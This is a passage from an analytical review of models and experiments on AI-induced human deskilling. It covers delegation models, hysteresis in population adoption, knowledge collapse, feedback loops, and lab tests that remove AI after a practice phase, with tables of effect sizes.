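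Greater reliability can have the same effect. If the tool that can do the whole task worked only 60% of the time, the worker would do the task anyway in case it failed, and output would be 1. Raising its reliability to 80% makes the worker stop, and output falls to 0.8. A tool that improves in steps could easily pass through this range, where it is good enough that people stop doing the task themselves but still fails often.

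The loss disappears if the worker can check the AI's answer before deciding how much work to do. It also depends on the type of task. In this model, extra work adds nothing once the task is finished. If returns to extra work diminish more gradually, as with a logarithmic output function, a more capable tool always raises output.

When Aouad and colleagues assume that skilled workers are better at checking the AI's output, the population can split into a skilled and an unskilled group. Experts notice when the AI has failed and step in, so they keep practising, while beginners trust it and get little practice. This split is possible even if experts benefit most from the tool, whereas in *The Augmentation Trap* experts keep their skill because the tool offers them little.

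### How much depends on the assumptions

The least realistic assumption seems to be that skill falls in proportion to delegation. A surgeon who performs seven out of eight operations by hand probably doesn't lose an eighth of their skill. Many skills may need only a minimum amount of practice to maintain, and if that minimum is below 87.5% of the work, the loss at α = 1 disappears. Caosun and Aral also prove a version of their result with fewer restrictions on the equations, but it still requires the first bit of AI use to lower skill.

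Using one rate for learning and forgetting affects the size of the result more than its direction. If forgetting were three times slower than learning, a worker who delegated 12.5% would settle at a skill of 0.95 instead of 0.875. If forgetting were twice as fast as learning, they would settle at 0.78. The relearning rate also determines how easily people can return to working without AI. In the model, a worker who stops using AI recovers half of the lost skill in 2.3 years and eventually all of it, which is optimistic for a profession in which nobody has time to retrain. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) separates the two rates and lets workers imitate each other, and finds that a return to unaided work depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget.

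Caosun and Aral also assume that working with AI teaches nothing. They acknowledge that this excludes tools that build skill, and that a programmer who delegates routine code might lose fluency but get better at designing systems. Because their model has only one kind of skill, it can represent only the loss. Changing the assumption that AI teaches nothing can reverse the conclusion. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), human and machine ability affect each other, and the outcomes include both augmentation and decline.

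*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models workers who learn while working with AI, and treats the AI's capability and reliability separately. The firm pays to keep workers involved because it needs them when the AI fails. If workers can change employers, a more capable AI gives the firm another reason to involve them, because they can learn more from it and prefer jobs that build skill. A perfectly reliable AI leaves workers no failures to stay ready for, but involvement does not always fall as reliability rises. It can be highest when the AI mostly works but sometimes fails.

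### If the AI keeps improving

Caosun and Aral hold α fixed but note that it tends to rise in practice. Their equations for the worked case imply, though they do not report this, that when β = 1 the value of a unit of skill does not depend on α, and the rule u = (α − 0.75)/2 therefore stays optimal even for someone who foresees every increase in α.

Suppose α starts at 0.75 and rises by 0.1 a year. After ten years, the worker delegates half of the work. Output has risen every year to reach 1.28, while skill has steadily fallen to 0.66. An employer who tracks only output would see only improvement. In an outage, this worker would produce 0.66, a third less than someone who had never used AI.

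If the tool then stopped improving, skill would continue to fall until it reached 0.5, and output would fall to about 1.13. If the same tool had arrived all at once, skill would have been 0.52 after ten years instead of 0.66, but it would have settled at the same 0.5. In this model, gradual improvement delays the loss of skill but doesn't reduce the eventual loss.

It does keep output from falling below its level without AI, as long as α takes less than about fifty years to climb from 0.75 to 1.25. A steady-state loss of output is therefore mainly a risk with tools that stop improving at a mediocre level. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, lets α rise in a firm with junior and senior staff and finds a similar pattern. The firm loses the ability to do work the AI can't handle long before it loses much output.

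When β is well below 1, timing can matter more. In the example with a threshold of 1.67, a short-sighted beginner who practised without AI for about four years would cross the threshold and go on to become an expert. But the threshold rises with α. At α = 3 it is 3.33, which takes eleven years of practice to reach, and beyond α = 3.5 even a full expert starts to delegate and eventually loses all their skill. A few years of practice before getting access to AI would protect such a worker only if the tool did not improve much afterwards.

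Usage can also change while the tool stays the same. People often check a new system's output carefully at first, then gradually start accepting whatever it produces, which lowers β. Caosun and Aral warn that a workplace could drift from regime IV into regime II in this way without anyone deciding to change anything.

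## Models of a whole population adopting AI

The worker in *The Augmentation Trap* decides how much to delegate without considering what colleagues do. Most people watch their colleagues, and when they copy one another, a slow improvement in AI can lead to a sudden jump in the number of people who use it. If AI later becomes less useful, they may keep using it.

In 2026, researchers published several models of whole populations adopting AI. Nobody has yet fitted them to data on actual AI adoption, so their numbers illustrate how a mechanism works and are not forecasts.

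### A slow cause with a sudden effect

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a large population in which everyone does the same kind of task, such as writing. At any moment each person works either alone or with AI, and earns

- alone: b_h·s
- with AI: b_a − c·x

Here s is the person's own skill, which lies between a floor η and 1, and b_h is what full skill is worth. The basic benefit of AI-assisted work is b_a, the share of people using AI is x, and the strength of *crowding* is c. Crowding arises because AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so a polished cover letter, for example, stands out less when every other applicant has one too.

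Skill changes at a rate ε:

- alone: ds/dt = ε(1 − s)
- with AI: ds/dt = ε(η − s)

Practice therefore raises skill towards 1, and reliance on AI lets it fall towards η. Each person occasionally compares their earnings with those of someone picked at random, and is more likely to copy them if they earn more. People also switch at random, at a small rate m.

Adoption now has two opposing effects. As more people use AI, average skill falls, which makes working alone less beneficial and AI more attractive. But crowding also grows, which makes AI less attractive. If b_h(1 − η) exceeds c by more than 8m, the loss of skill has the stronger effect, and for some values of b_a the population has two stable states, one with few AI users and high average skill, and one where most people use AI and average skill is low. After a small disturbance, the population returns to the stable state it was in.

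Frigerio and colleagues work through a case with b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002. Solving their equations for a benefit that first rises slowly and then falls slowly gives these shares of people using AI:

| Benefit of AI (b_a) | Share using AI as the benefit rises | Share using AI as the benefit falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

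As the benefit of using AI increases, adoption rises slowly to about 5%, then jumps to more than 99% at a benefit of about 0.925, without any abrupt change in the AI itself. When the benefit decreases again, adoption stays above 90% until the benefit has fallen to about 0.325, then collapses. This is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a cause does not undo its effect. At a benefit of 0.60, whether most people use AI depends on the population's history.

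The equations also imply that the jump lowers average earnings, from about 0.95 just before it to 0.68 just after. At a benefit of 0.60, people earn about 0.99 in the state with little AI and 0.35 in the state with a lot. They end up in the second state because they copy whoever is doing better today, without foreseeing how switching will affect their own skill. Each new user also makes everyone else's AI-assisted work slightly less valuable.

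Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, find a similarly steep drop in a model of a whole society. On scales that run up to 1, human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90, and to 0.05 at 0.95. The authors also give slower rates of skill loss for aviation and for PISA, an international test of school pupils, and expect higher thresholds for both. Those rates describe how fast skill fades but not how people take up AI.

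### Why the trap is smaller when people differ

The range from 0.325 to 0.925 comes from a simplified version of the model, in which people who work without AI are only as skilled as the population average. That assumption is reasonable if everyone switches so often that those now working without AI were using it recently. If people stick to their choices, those who work without AI stay good at it, and working without AI remains attractive even when most others have stopped doing so.

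Frigerio and colleagues capture this with a ratio,

r = 0.69 × τ / t½

where t½ is the time an unpractised skill takes to lose half its strength and τ is roughly how long a person's choice lasts. The pull of skill loss towards AI shrinks from b_h(1 − η) to b_h(1 − η)/(1 + r). With r around 1, adoption jumps at a benefit of 0.96 and falls back at 0.79, so the range with two stable states is less than a third as wide. It disappears when r reaches about 2.8, which means that choices last about four times as long as the skill's half-life. Studies of skill loss put that half-life at weeks to months for mental skills. If it is two months, people who keep to one way of working for most of a year would escape the collective trap.

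The drawback of a larger r would be greater inequality in skill. When 40% of people use AI, average skill in the example is 0.6 whatever the value of r. With a small r, nearly everyone is close to 0.6, but with r around 3, most people are close to either full skill or none. A survey that reported only the average would not show this difference.

Surprisingly, the model also implies that AI is harder to give up when it produces more varied work. Greater variety weakens crowding, so it corresponds to a lower c. Reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changes the point at which adoption jumps, but it lowers the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues don't recommend making AI's work less varied, since the calculation holds everything else fixed, including how useful the AI is.

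A better remedy is to raise η, the skill that people keep while using AI. When r is 1, the two stable states merge into one if regular users keep roughly half of full skill. Experiments are needed to test whether any tool lets users keep that much.

### What it takes to go back

Lambiotte, whose model gives learning and forgetting separate speeds, considers a population in which everyone uses AI and has lost the skill. A person who quits using AI does badly at first and improves with practice. As they improve, others become more likely to copy them, but the quitter may also give up and return to AI. The population goes back to unaided work if, on average, more than one AI user copies each quitter before that quitter gives up.

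Lambiotte proves that this happens only if the quitter's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than the value of AI-assisted work. When people respond only weakly to differences in earnings, the threshold is

θ = q / (1 + q)

where q is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider their choice. Suppose people reconsider once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks, so that q is 0.4. The formula gives 0.29, and the exact answer for the stronger response that Lambiotte uses is 0.32. The population then goes back only when AI-assisted work is worth less than about a third of an expert's. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so they go back while AI is still worth almost half as much as an expert.

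The speed of forgetting doesn't affect whether unaided work spreads, because people who quit using AI start with no skill whether they forgot quickly or slowly. In simulations with 20 quitters among 10,000 AI users, a fourfold difference in the speed of forgetting did not change whether unaided work spread.

Forgetting matters earlier, when a population is still divided. With AI worth 0.6, a population tips towards full adoption once 71% of people use AI if skills fade slowly, or 48% if they fade four times as fast. The outcome also depends on who has the skill, so populations with the same adoption and average skill can end up in opposite states. In Lambiotte's main example, a unit of skill counts about three times as much when it belongs to someone who still works unaided.

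A temporary advantage can lock people into using AI. Lambiotte starts with a population that mostly works unaided while AI is worth 0.6, temporarily doubles that value to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restores it. If people reconsider whether to use AI each week, none of 20 simulated populations stayed with it after 15 weeks of low prices, 30% did after 16 weeks, and all did after 17. If skills fade a quarter as fast, lock-in takes about 37 weeks. In this model, a company that sells AI below cost for half a year could keep its customers after raising the price, because they can no longer do the work well themselves.

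Lambiotte also varies how fast AI improves. On the same weekly timescale, half the population has adopted AI by the time its value reaches 1.11 if the improvement takes two years, and 0.86 if it takes about seventy. Adoption rises abruptly in both cases, so slower improvement delays the jump but does not prevent it, and the jump comes while the AI is less useful.

These timescales are probably too short for many professions. If relearning takes two years and people still reconsider weekly, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.02, so almost nothing would bring them back. The threshold rises to 0.5 if they reconsider only once a year. Retraining for a difficult skill works only for people who commit to it long enough, which is one reason to pay them while they retrain. In many workplaces, a manager would have to make that commitment, and neither Lambiotte nor Frigerio and colleagues model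 managers.

Lambiotte expects tools that keep users engaged to slow forgetting, which makes lock-in take longer but doesn't change the threshold for return. This seems to conflict with the advice to raise η, but skill in Lambiotte's model always fades to zero eventually. A tool that instead stops the loss partway can remove the trap.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People who learn something often help others learn it too. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own system, but if they post the solution on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, thousands of others can use it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI removes the programmer's reason to look for the bug.

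In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A person who makes an effort e to learn has case knowledge of precision

Y = σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ

where σ⁻² is what they knew beforehand, λ_I is how much their effort teaches them, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about the case. The same effort adds to the general knowledge X that everyone shares:

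1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²

Here I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ_G is how much each person contributes per unit of effort. Σ² is how much the world changes from one period to the next, which makes old knowledge less useful.

More accurate advice raises Y directly, so a person gains less from studying the case and makes less effort. Shared knowledge then grows more slowly, and because the world keeps changing, X falls. Understanding the case is worth less when people have less general knowledge, so effort falls again. As in the argument about gradual disempowerment, each person is choosing sensibly, because their own contribution to X is too small for them to notice.

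The effect of more accurate AI on shared knowledge depends on how strongly people's effort responds to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α/α, which makes the elasticity of effort 1/(α − 1). If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI steadily reduces shared knowledge, without a tipping point. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point below which shared knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI raises that tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy shared knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

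At an elasticity of 4, which is high, people cut their effort by about a third when the reward for learning falls by 10%. A programmer deciding whether to spend an evening on a bug might react that strongly, but a medical student who has to pass exams probably wouldn't. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, similarly says in its summary that where training is mandatory, AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it.

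Welfare in the model rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. Improving the advice helps people a lot when it is poor but adds little once it is good, while the loss of shared knowledge does more harm the less of it remains. For very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α times the accuracy that causes collapse. Collapse of this kind requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes it. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but overestimated that level by a quarter could therefore cause a collapse.

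Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless propose a policy that aims for this point. A regulator first blocks all AI advice, so that people go back to learning and rebuild shared knowledge. It then allows the advice permanently, but adds enough noise to keep its accuracy at the best level. If shared knowledge is still plentiful, the regulator can skip the moratorium. If it has fallen too far, even a moratorium fails. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over the very long run, so their measure ignores the harm to people who live through a moratorium of any finite length.

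The other recommendation, to improve how people pool what they learn, is much easier to accept. In the model, doing so always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, and nobody has to give up good advice.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for a single period. Real generations overlap, and older experts often spend much of their time passing on what they know. They do this for the sake of their apprentices or their reputation, so AI advice does not remove their motive. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who some anthropologists think helped humans evolve long lives by caring for their grandchildren. Robbins would create senior posts in fields such as medicine and law for people who check and correct AI output, rather than degrade AI advice.

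This objection is right that shared knowledge need not collapse completely. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves show that any steady inflow of knowledge that doesn't depend on learners' effort keeps it above zero. But more accurate AI advice still lowers it, and the inflow from experts isn't guaranteed. If today's beginners never acquire the skill, about a generation later there will be no experts left to pass it on.

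A more serious problem is that AI in the main model neither holds nor discovers general knowledge. In practice, someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms gets general medical knowledge along with the advice, and AI already produces new knowledge in areas such as mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated knowledge in an extension and find that it raises shared knowledge, while more accurate advice still reduces it. They treat AI-generated knowledge and the accuracy of advice as separate quantities, but the same technical progress tends to increase both. In fields where AI makes discoveries quickly, shared knowledge may well grow while human learning declines, so the danger there would be greater dependence on AI rather than collapse.

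### When AI systems learn from their users

In all these models, people change and the AI stays the same or improves on a fixed schedule. Joint development also requires the AI to change in response to people. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. People's choices produce data, developers train a system on the data, the system influences people's next choices, and those choices become data for the next round of training.

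The loop can produce results that nobody wanted. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways, even though the advice to each driver was reasonable. In a simulation of predictive policing, the system sent officers to the districts with the most recorded crime. They found more crime there because they were looking, so the system sent them back, and the recorded pattern of crime drifted away from the real one.

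As people publish more AI-written text, developers train new language models on the output of old ones, and the new models can lose variety and accuracy. Researchers call this *model collapse*. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats it as a social dilemma, because each person gains by handing a task to AI while widespread use makes later models worse. Developers can improve a model by asking people to rate its answers and training the next version on the ratings, which add human judgement that the old model did not have.

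It is hard to say how strong these loops are in practice. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outside researchers rarely know what a system recommended before a person made a choice, or how often its developer retrained it. Testing the claim that people and AI improve together would require records of the recommendations, people's responses and each retraining. Technology companies have most of these data but seldom publish them.

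### Why faster updating can make people learn less

A tight feedback loop, which OpenAI presented in 2023 as a benefit of gradual release, can also do harm. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who each start with one piece of information about some unknown quantity. They then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts and towards the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. The AI's output a changes according to

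a_next = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m

where m is a weighted average of what people currently believe. With ρ close to 1, the AI updates slowly. With ρ close to 0, it follows current beliefs closely. Everyone eventually agrees, and the ideal result is the plain average of all the original information.

Take a population in which two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and in which members of the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as members of different groups. The majority's information should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI it has 78%, because members of the majority mostly hear one another. The formulas in the paper give these figures for an AI whose training gives the majority its fair weight of two-thirds:

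| Weight people give the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 67% |
| 5% in the majority, 95% in the minority | 86% | 68% |

If the minority and the majority rely on the AI equally, it helps whether it updates quickly or slowly. If the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly uses it, fast updating makes the result worse than having no AI. Members of the minority replace their own beliefs with the AI's output, and the AI then treats that output as their information when it updates. An AI that updates slowly stays close to what people believed before it influenced them, so it preserves the minority's information.

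Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that improve on having no AI across a range of levels of segregation and patterns of use, since no developer knows these exactly. Such weights exist when the AI updates slowly, but practically none exist once it updates faster than some threshold. In the model, separate AIs, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic, always help, and replacing them with one general AI makes people's beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

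The model's assumptions favour slow updating. People receive information only at the start, and the quantity they want to know never changes, so an AI that updates quickly has nothing new to learn. In an epidemic, an AI that still relied on last year's beliefs would be dangerous. The result is best read as a warning only about data drawn from beliefs that the AI itself has shaped.

It also concerns how quickly a system absorbs people's beliefs, which is different from how often a developer releases a stronger model. A developer could release new models every month and still avoid this problem by training them on fresh measurements or on text that people wrote without AI. That text will become harder to find as more people write with AI.

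## Laboratory experiments that give people AI and then remove it

The models of deskilling are based on the assumption that people who rely on AI end up worse at working without it. Researchers can check this in about an hour with a withdrawal test. They randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able at the start, so a gap between them on the final test should come from the practice phase.

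These experiments have found everything from a clear loss to a clear gain.

### Fractions and reading passages

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States through a website that pays people to take part in studies. They ran three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with problems that took three steps. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution to each problem already loaded, so they could get it by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared and everyone got three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

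The second experiment repeated the first but began with a short test of fractions. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test, with five questions in the practice phase and three afterwards. These are the results once the AI had gone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
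|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the skip rates in the second experiment.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve that many by asking it for answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the people who were worst at fractions remained mainly in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used the pretest to decide whom to keep, and each group lost about 12% of its members. The gap was then 6 points, or 7 among people who had solved every pretest problem, and these are the more reliable estimates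 for fractions.

Even that may be a little high, for two reasons. First, the instructions in the second experiment urged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. Someone who has used a pen for eleven problems will probably use it for the last three. Second, the first of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice phase of both fraction experiments. The control group had worked through it by hand a few minutes earlier, so a third of the test partly measured memory for that problem. The reading test used new passages, so it doesn't have this second weakness.

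### People who ask for answers and people who ask for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. About 61% had mainly asked it for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. On the final test, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who had not used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who asked for answers also skipped problems 13% of the time, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

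People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers harms learning or that asking for hints is safe. The 37 people who ignored the assistant practised without help, just like the control group, but scored 12 points higher. AI can't have caused this, since they didn't use it, and they were probably better at fractions or more interested in them. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group, and differences between the kinds of people who make each choice could produce a gap of that size even if using AI had no effect. The groups did score about the same on the pretest, but it had only three one-step problems, so it is a weak check for such differences.

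### Lost ability, lost persistence or annoyance

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty and anyone who skipped had decided not to try. Skipped problems count as unsolved, and by a rough calculation from the paper's averages, about half of the gap between the groups in each experiment comes from extra skips and half from extra wrong answers. In the first experiment, extra skips account for 9 of the 17 points and extra wrong answers for the other 8. The split is 3 and 3 in the second experiment and 7 and 6 in the third.

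Skipped problems and wrong answers don't neatly separate persistence from ability. The answer to a fraction problem is hard to guess, so a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions may skip it for lack of ability. A person who has run out of patience may type a careless answer, which counts as wrong.

Practice in the control group is a more plausible explanation than a real loss of ability, which seems the least likely one. The participants learned fractions at school, and people do not forget how to multiply them after using a chatbot for ten minutes. But solving eleven problems by hand is a decent refresher, and the people who asked for answers missed it. That would be a small case of never-skilling, or at least of failing to regain a rusty skill.

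Lower persistence could also account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make people expect problems to take less time, so working without AI feels slower than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can manage. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments didn't measure either of them.

Annoyance is another possible explanation. The AI group lost a very useful tool near the end of a small paid job, with no reward for carrying on. In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar and took it away, but it held only worked examples they had already seen or general tips on reading, which nobody would miss much. Annoyance should pass quickly, so a second test the next day would help to distinguish it from lost learning. Paying people for correct answers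 would also help, because it would give even annoyed people a reason to try.

### The closest thing to a replication

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran a similar experiment on fractions in August 2026 with 704 people in the United Kingdom, and published their analysis plan beforehand (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). Everyone practised on ten problems and then took a test of six. People who had practised with an ordinary assistant solved 62% of the test problems and people with no AI solved 65%, not a significant difference. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. The result is therefore consistent with the 6-point loss in the second American experiment, but it makes a 17-point loss hard to believe.

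Two features of the design may have reduced the harm. The researchers told people at the start that they would take the test without AI, which gave them a reason to learn and made losing the tool less of a shock. The assistant also offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only to people who asked for one. About 39% did so at least once, whereas 61% of the AI group in the American experiment had used the assistant mainly for answers. Even a small obstacle like having to ask may change what many people do.

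Maier and colleagues also tested two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. Some people received short feedback after each problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. People with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, roughly matching the group without AI, while people with AI but no feedback solved about 60%. A reward scheme that gave fewer points for AI-assisted answers had no detectable effect on either outcome.

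The evidence that the feedback affected test scores is borderline, because the effect is significant only in a one-sided test. But it is more informative than any comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, because the feedback was assigned at random.

### Logic puzzles and the price of help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied what people had to give up to get help. In each puzzle, people had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. The 124 people in the final sample worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could get help, then alone again for about 8 minutes. The help came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake, and each request revealed the correct place of one object.

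A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle phase. A request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, and a third group could not get help at all. Chance decided who was in which group, so the following comparisons are experimental:

| Group | Average requests | Rise in correctly placed objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
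| Expensive AI | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap AI | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

Everyone improved a lot, but the cheaper the help, the less they improved. This would be expected if help replaces practice, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in improvement between the cheap AI group and the group without AI, are significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, so chance could fairly easily have produced them. There is stronger evidence that people with cheap AI were slower by the end, taking about 20 seconds more per puzzle than people without AI, though people with expensive AI were as fast as those without it. Final accuracy was the same in all three groups.

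Unlike the fraction experiments, this experiment paid people for correct answers after the AI was removed. They stayed as accurate but took longer. This fits the suspicion that some of the wrong answers and skips in the fraction experiments came from people who had no reason to try, but it isn't proof, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also compared people who had asked for help with people who hadn't. After the help ended, the first group placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute and the second 3.86. However, people chose for themselves whether to ask. Of the 82 who could have, 33 never did, and they may well have been the ones who found the puzzles easy.

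### Separating a person's starting ability from what they learned

Eight minutes of puzzles give a rough measure of anyone's ability. A person who happens to do well in the first phase and averagely in the last will seem to have got worse, even if they learned something. Wu and colleagues deal with this by treating ability as a hidden quantity, θ, that affects both accuracy A and the logarithm of response time R. For the first phase,

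A₁ = μ_A + θ₁ + noise

R₁ = μ_R − θ₁ + noise

Here μ_A and μ_R are the values for a person of average starting ability. The minus sign is there because abler people take less time. The last phase has the same two equations with θ₃ in place of θ₁, and the model links the two abilities by

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

δ = α₀ + α_θ·θ₁ + α_solo·Solo + noise

The change in a person's ability, δ, can depend on their starting ability, θ₁, and on *Solo*, the share of their time in the middle phase that they spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. With two signals in each phase, the model can give a range of likely values for each person's θ₁ and δ, so a lucky score is not automatically counted as skill.

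The estimate of α₀ is 0.67, so an average participant gained about two-thirds of the typical spread in starting ability. The estimate of α_θ is −0.53, so people who started lower gained more. The estimate of α_solo is 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. The researchers calculate that one extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, is associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times at the end. When they replaced *Solo* with the number of requests, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

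If that is right, someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before asking for help learns more than someone who asks at once, even if the two ask equally often. Many teachers would agree. But the interval only just excludes zero, and participants chose for themselves how long to work before asking. The hidden-ability model corrects for luck and starting ability, but not for determination, which could make a person both work longer alone and learn more.

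### Why assisted scores overestimate skill

Wu and colleagues then predicted people's speed in the last phase from their speed in the middle one. The prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used AI and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. So if an AI user and a non-user were equally fast in the middle phase, the user would be slower in the last phase by about 0.37 objects per minute, or roughly a tenth of the average speed. This is because each request fills in one of six positions, and the middle-phase score counts that position as the person's own work.

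In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI advice and then without it. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31 across 97 people. Ranking them by their assisted scores would have predicted their unassisted performance worse than ranking them at random. A manager who promotes trainees based on AI-assisted work could likewise favor those who do worse without AI.

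### Developers learning a new library

Most adults once knew how to do fractions, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new, which is closer to the first years of a career. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

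The AI group scored about 50% and the control group about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. (Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports 67% for the control group in its summary, which is slightly too high for a 4.15-point gap.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when they check code that AI writes.

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, at 23 minutes against 25, and the difference was not significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 people with AI finished both programs, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

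Errors may explain much of the difference in learning. The typical developer in the control group ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning material covered by the quiz. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the number of errors separately.

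Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
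| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group. Only the people who had AI write everything saved much time. The table is a useful source of ideas, but it can't show that asking about concepts protects learning, because the groups are tiny, the developers chose their own approach, and weaker programmers are more likely to need an AI to fix the same program repeatedly.

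The main result is more reliable, though 52 people is still a small sample. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap. The pilots also revealed a general problem for online research. In the first two, 35% and then about 25% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and a clear warning did not stop them. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment site and checked recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools and required answers as fractions, which discourages using a calculator but not a chatbot. The true loss from AI could be larger than they found if some of their control group cheated during practice, or smaller if more of the control group than of the AI group cheated on the test.

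### Comparing the sizes

The studies use different tests, so the fairest common unit is the standard deviation, which measures a gap against the normal spread of scores.

| Study | Task | People compared | Effect of AI on the unassisted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 1 | Fractions | 305 | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | Fractions | 585 | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 3 | Reading | 168 | −0.42 |
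| Maier and colleagues | Fractions | 283 | about −0.09 |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap AI | Logic puzzles (gain in speed) | 85 | about −0.28 |
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | 52 | −0.74 |

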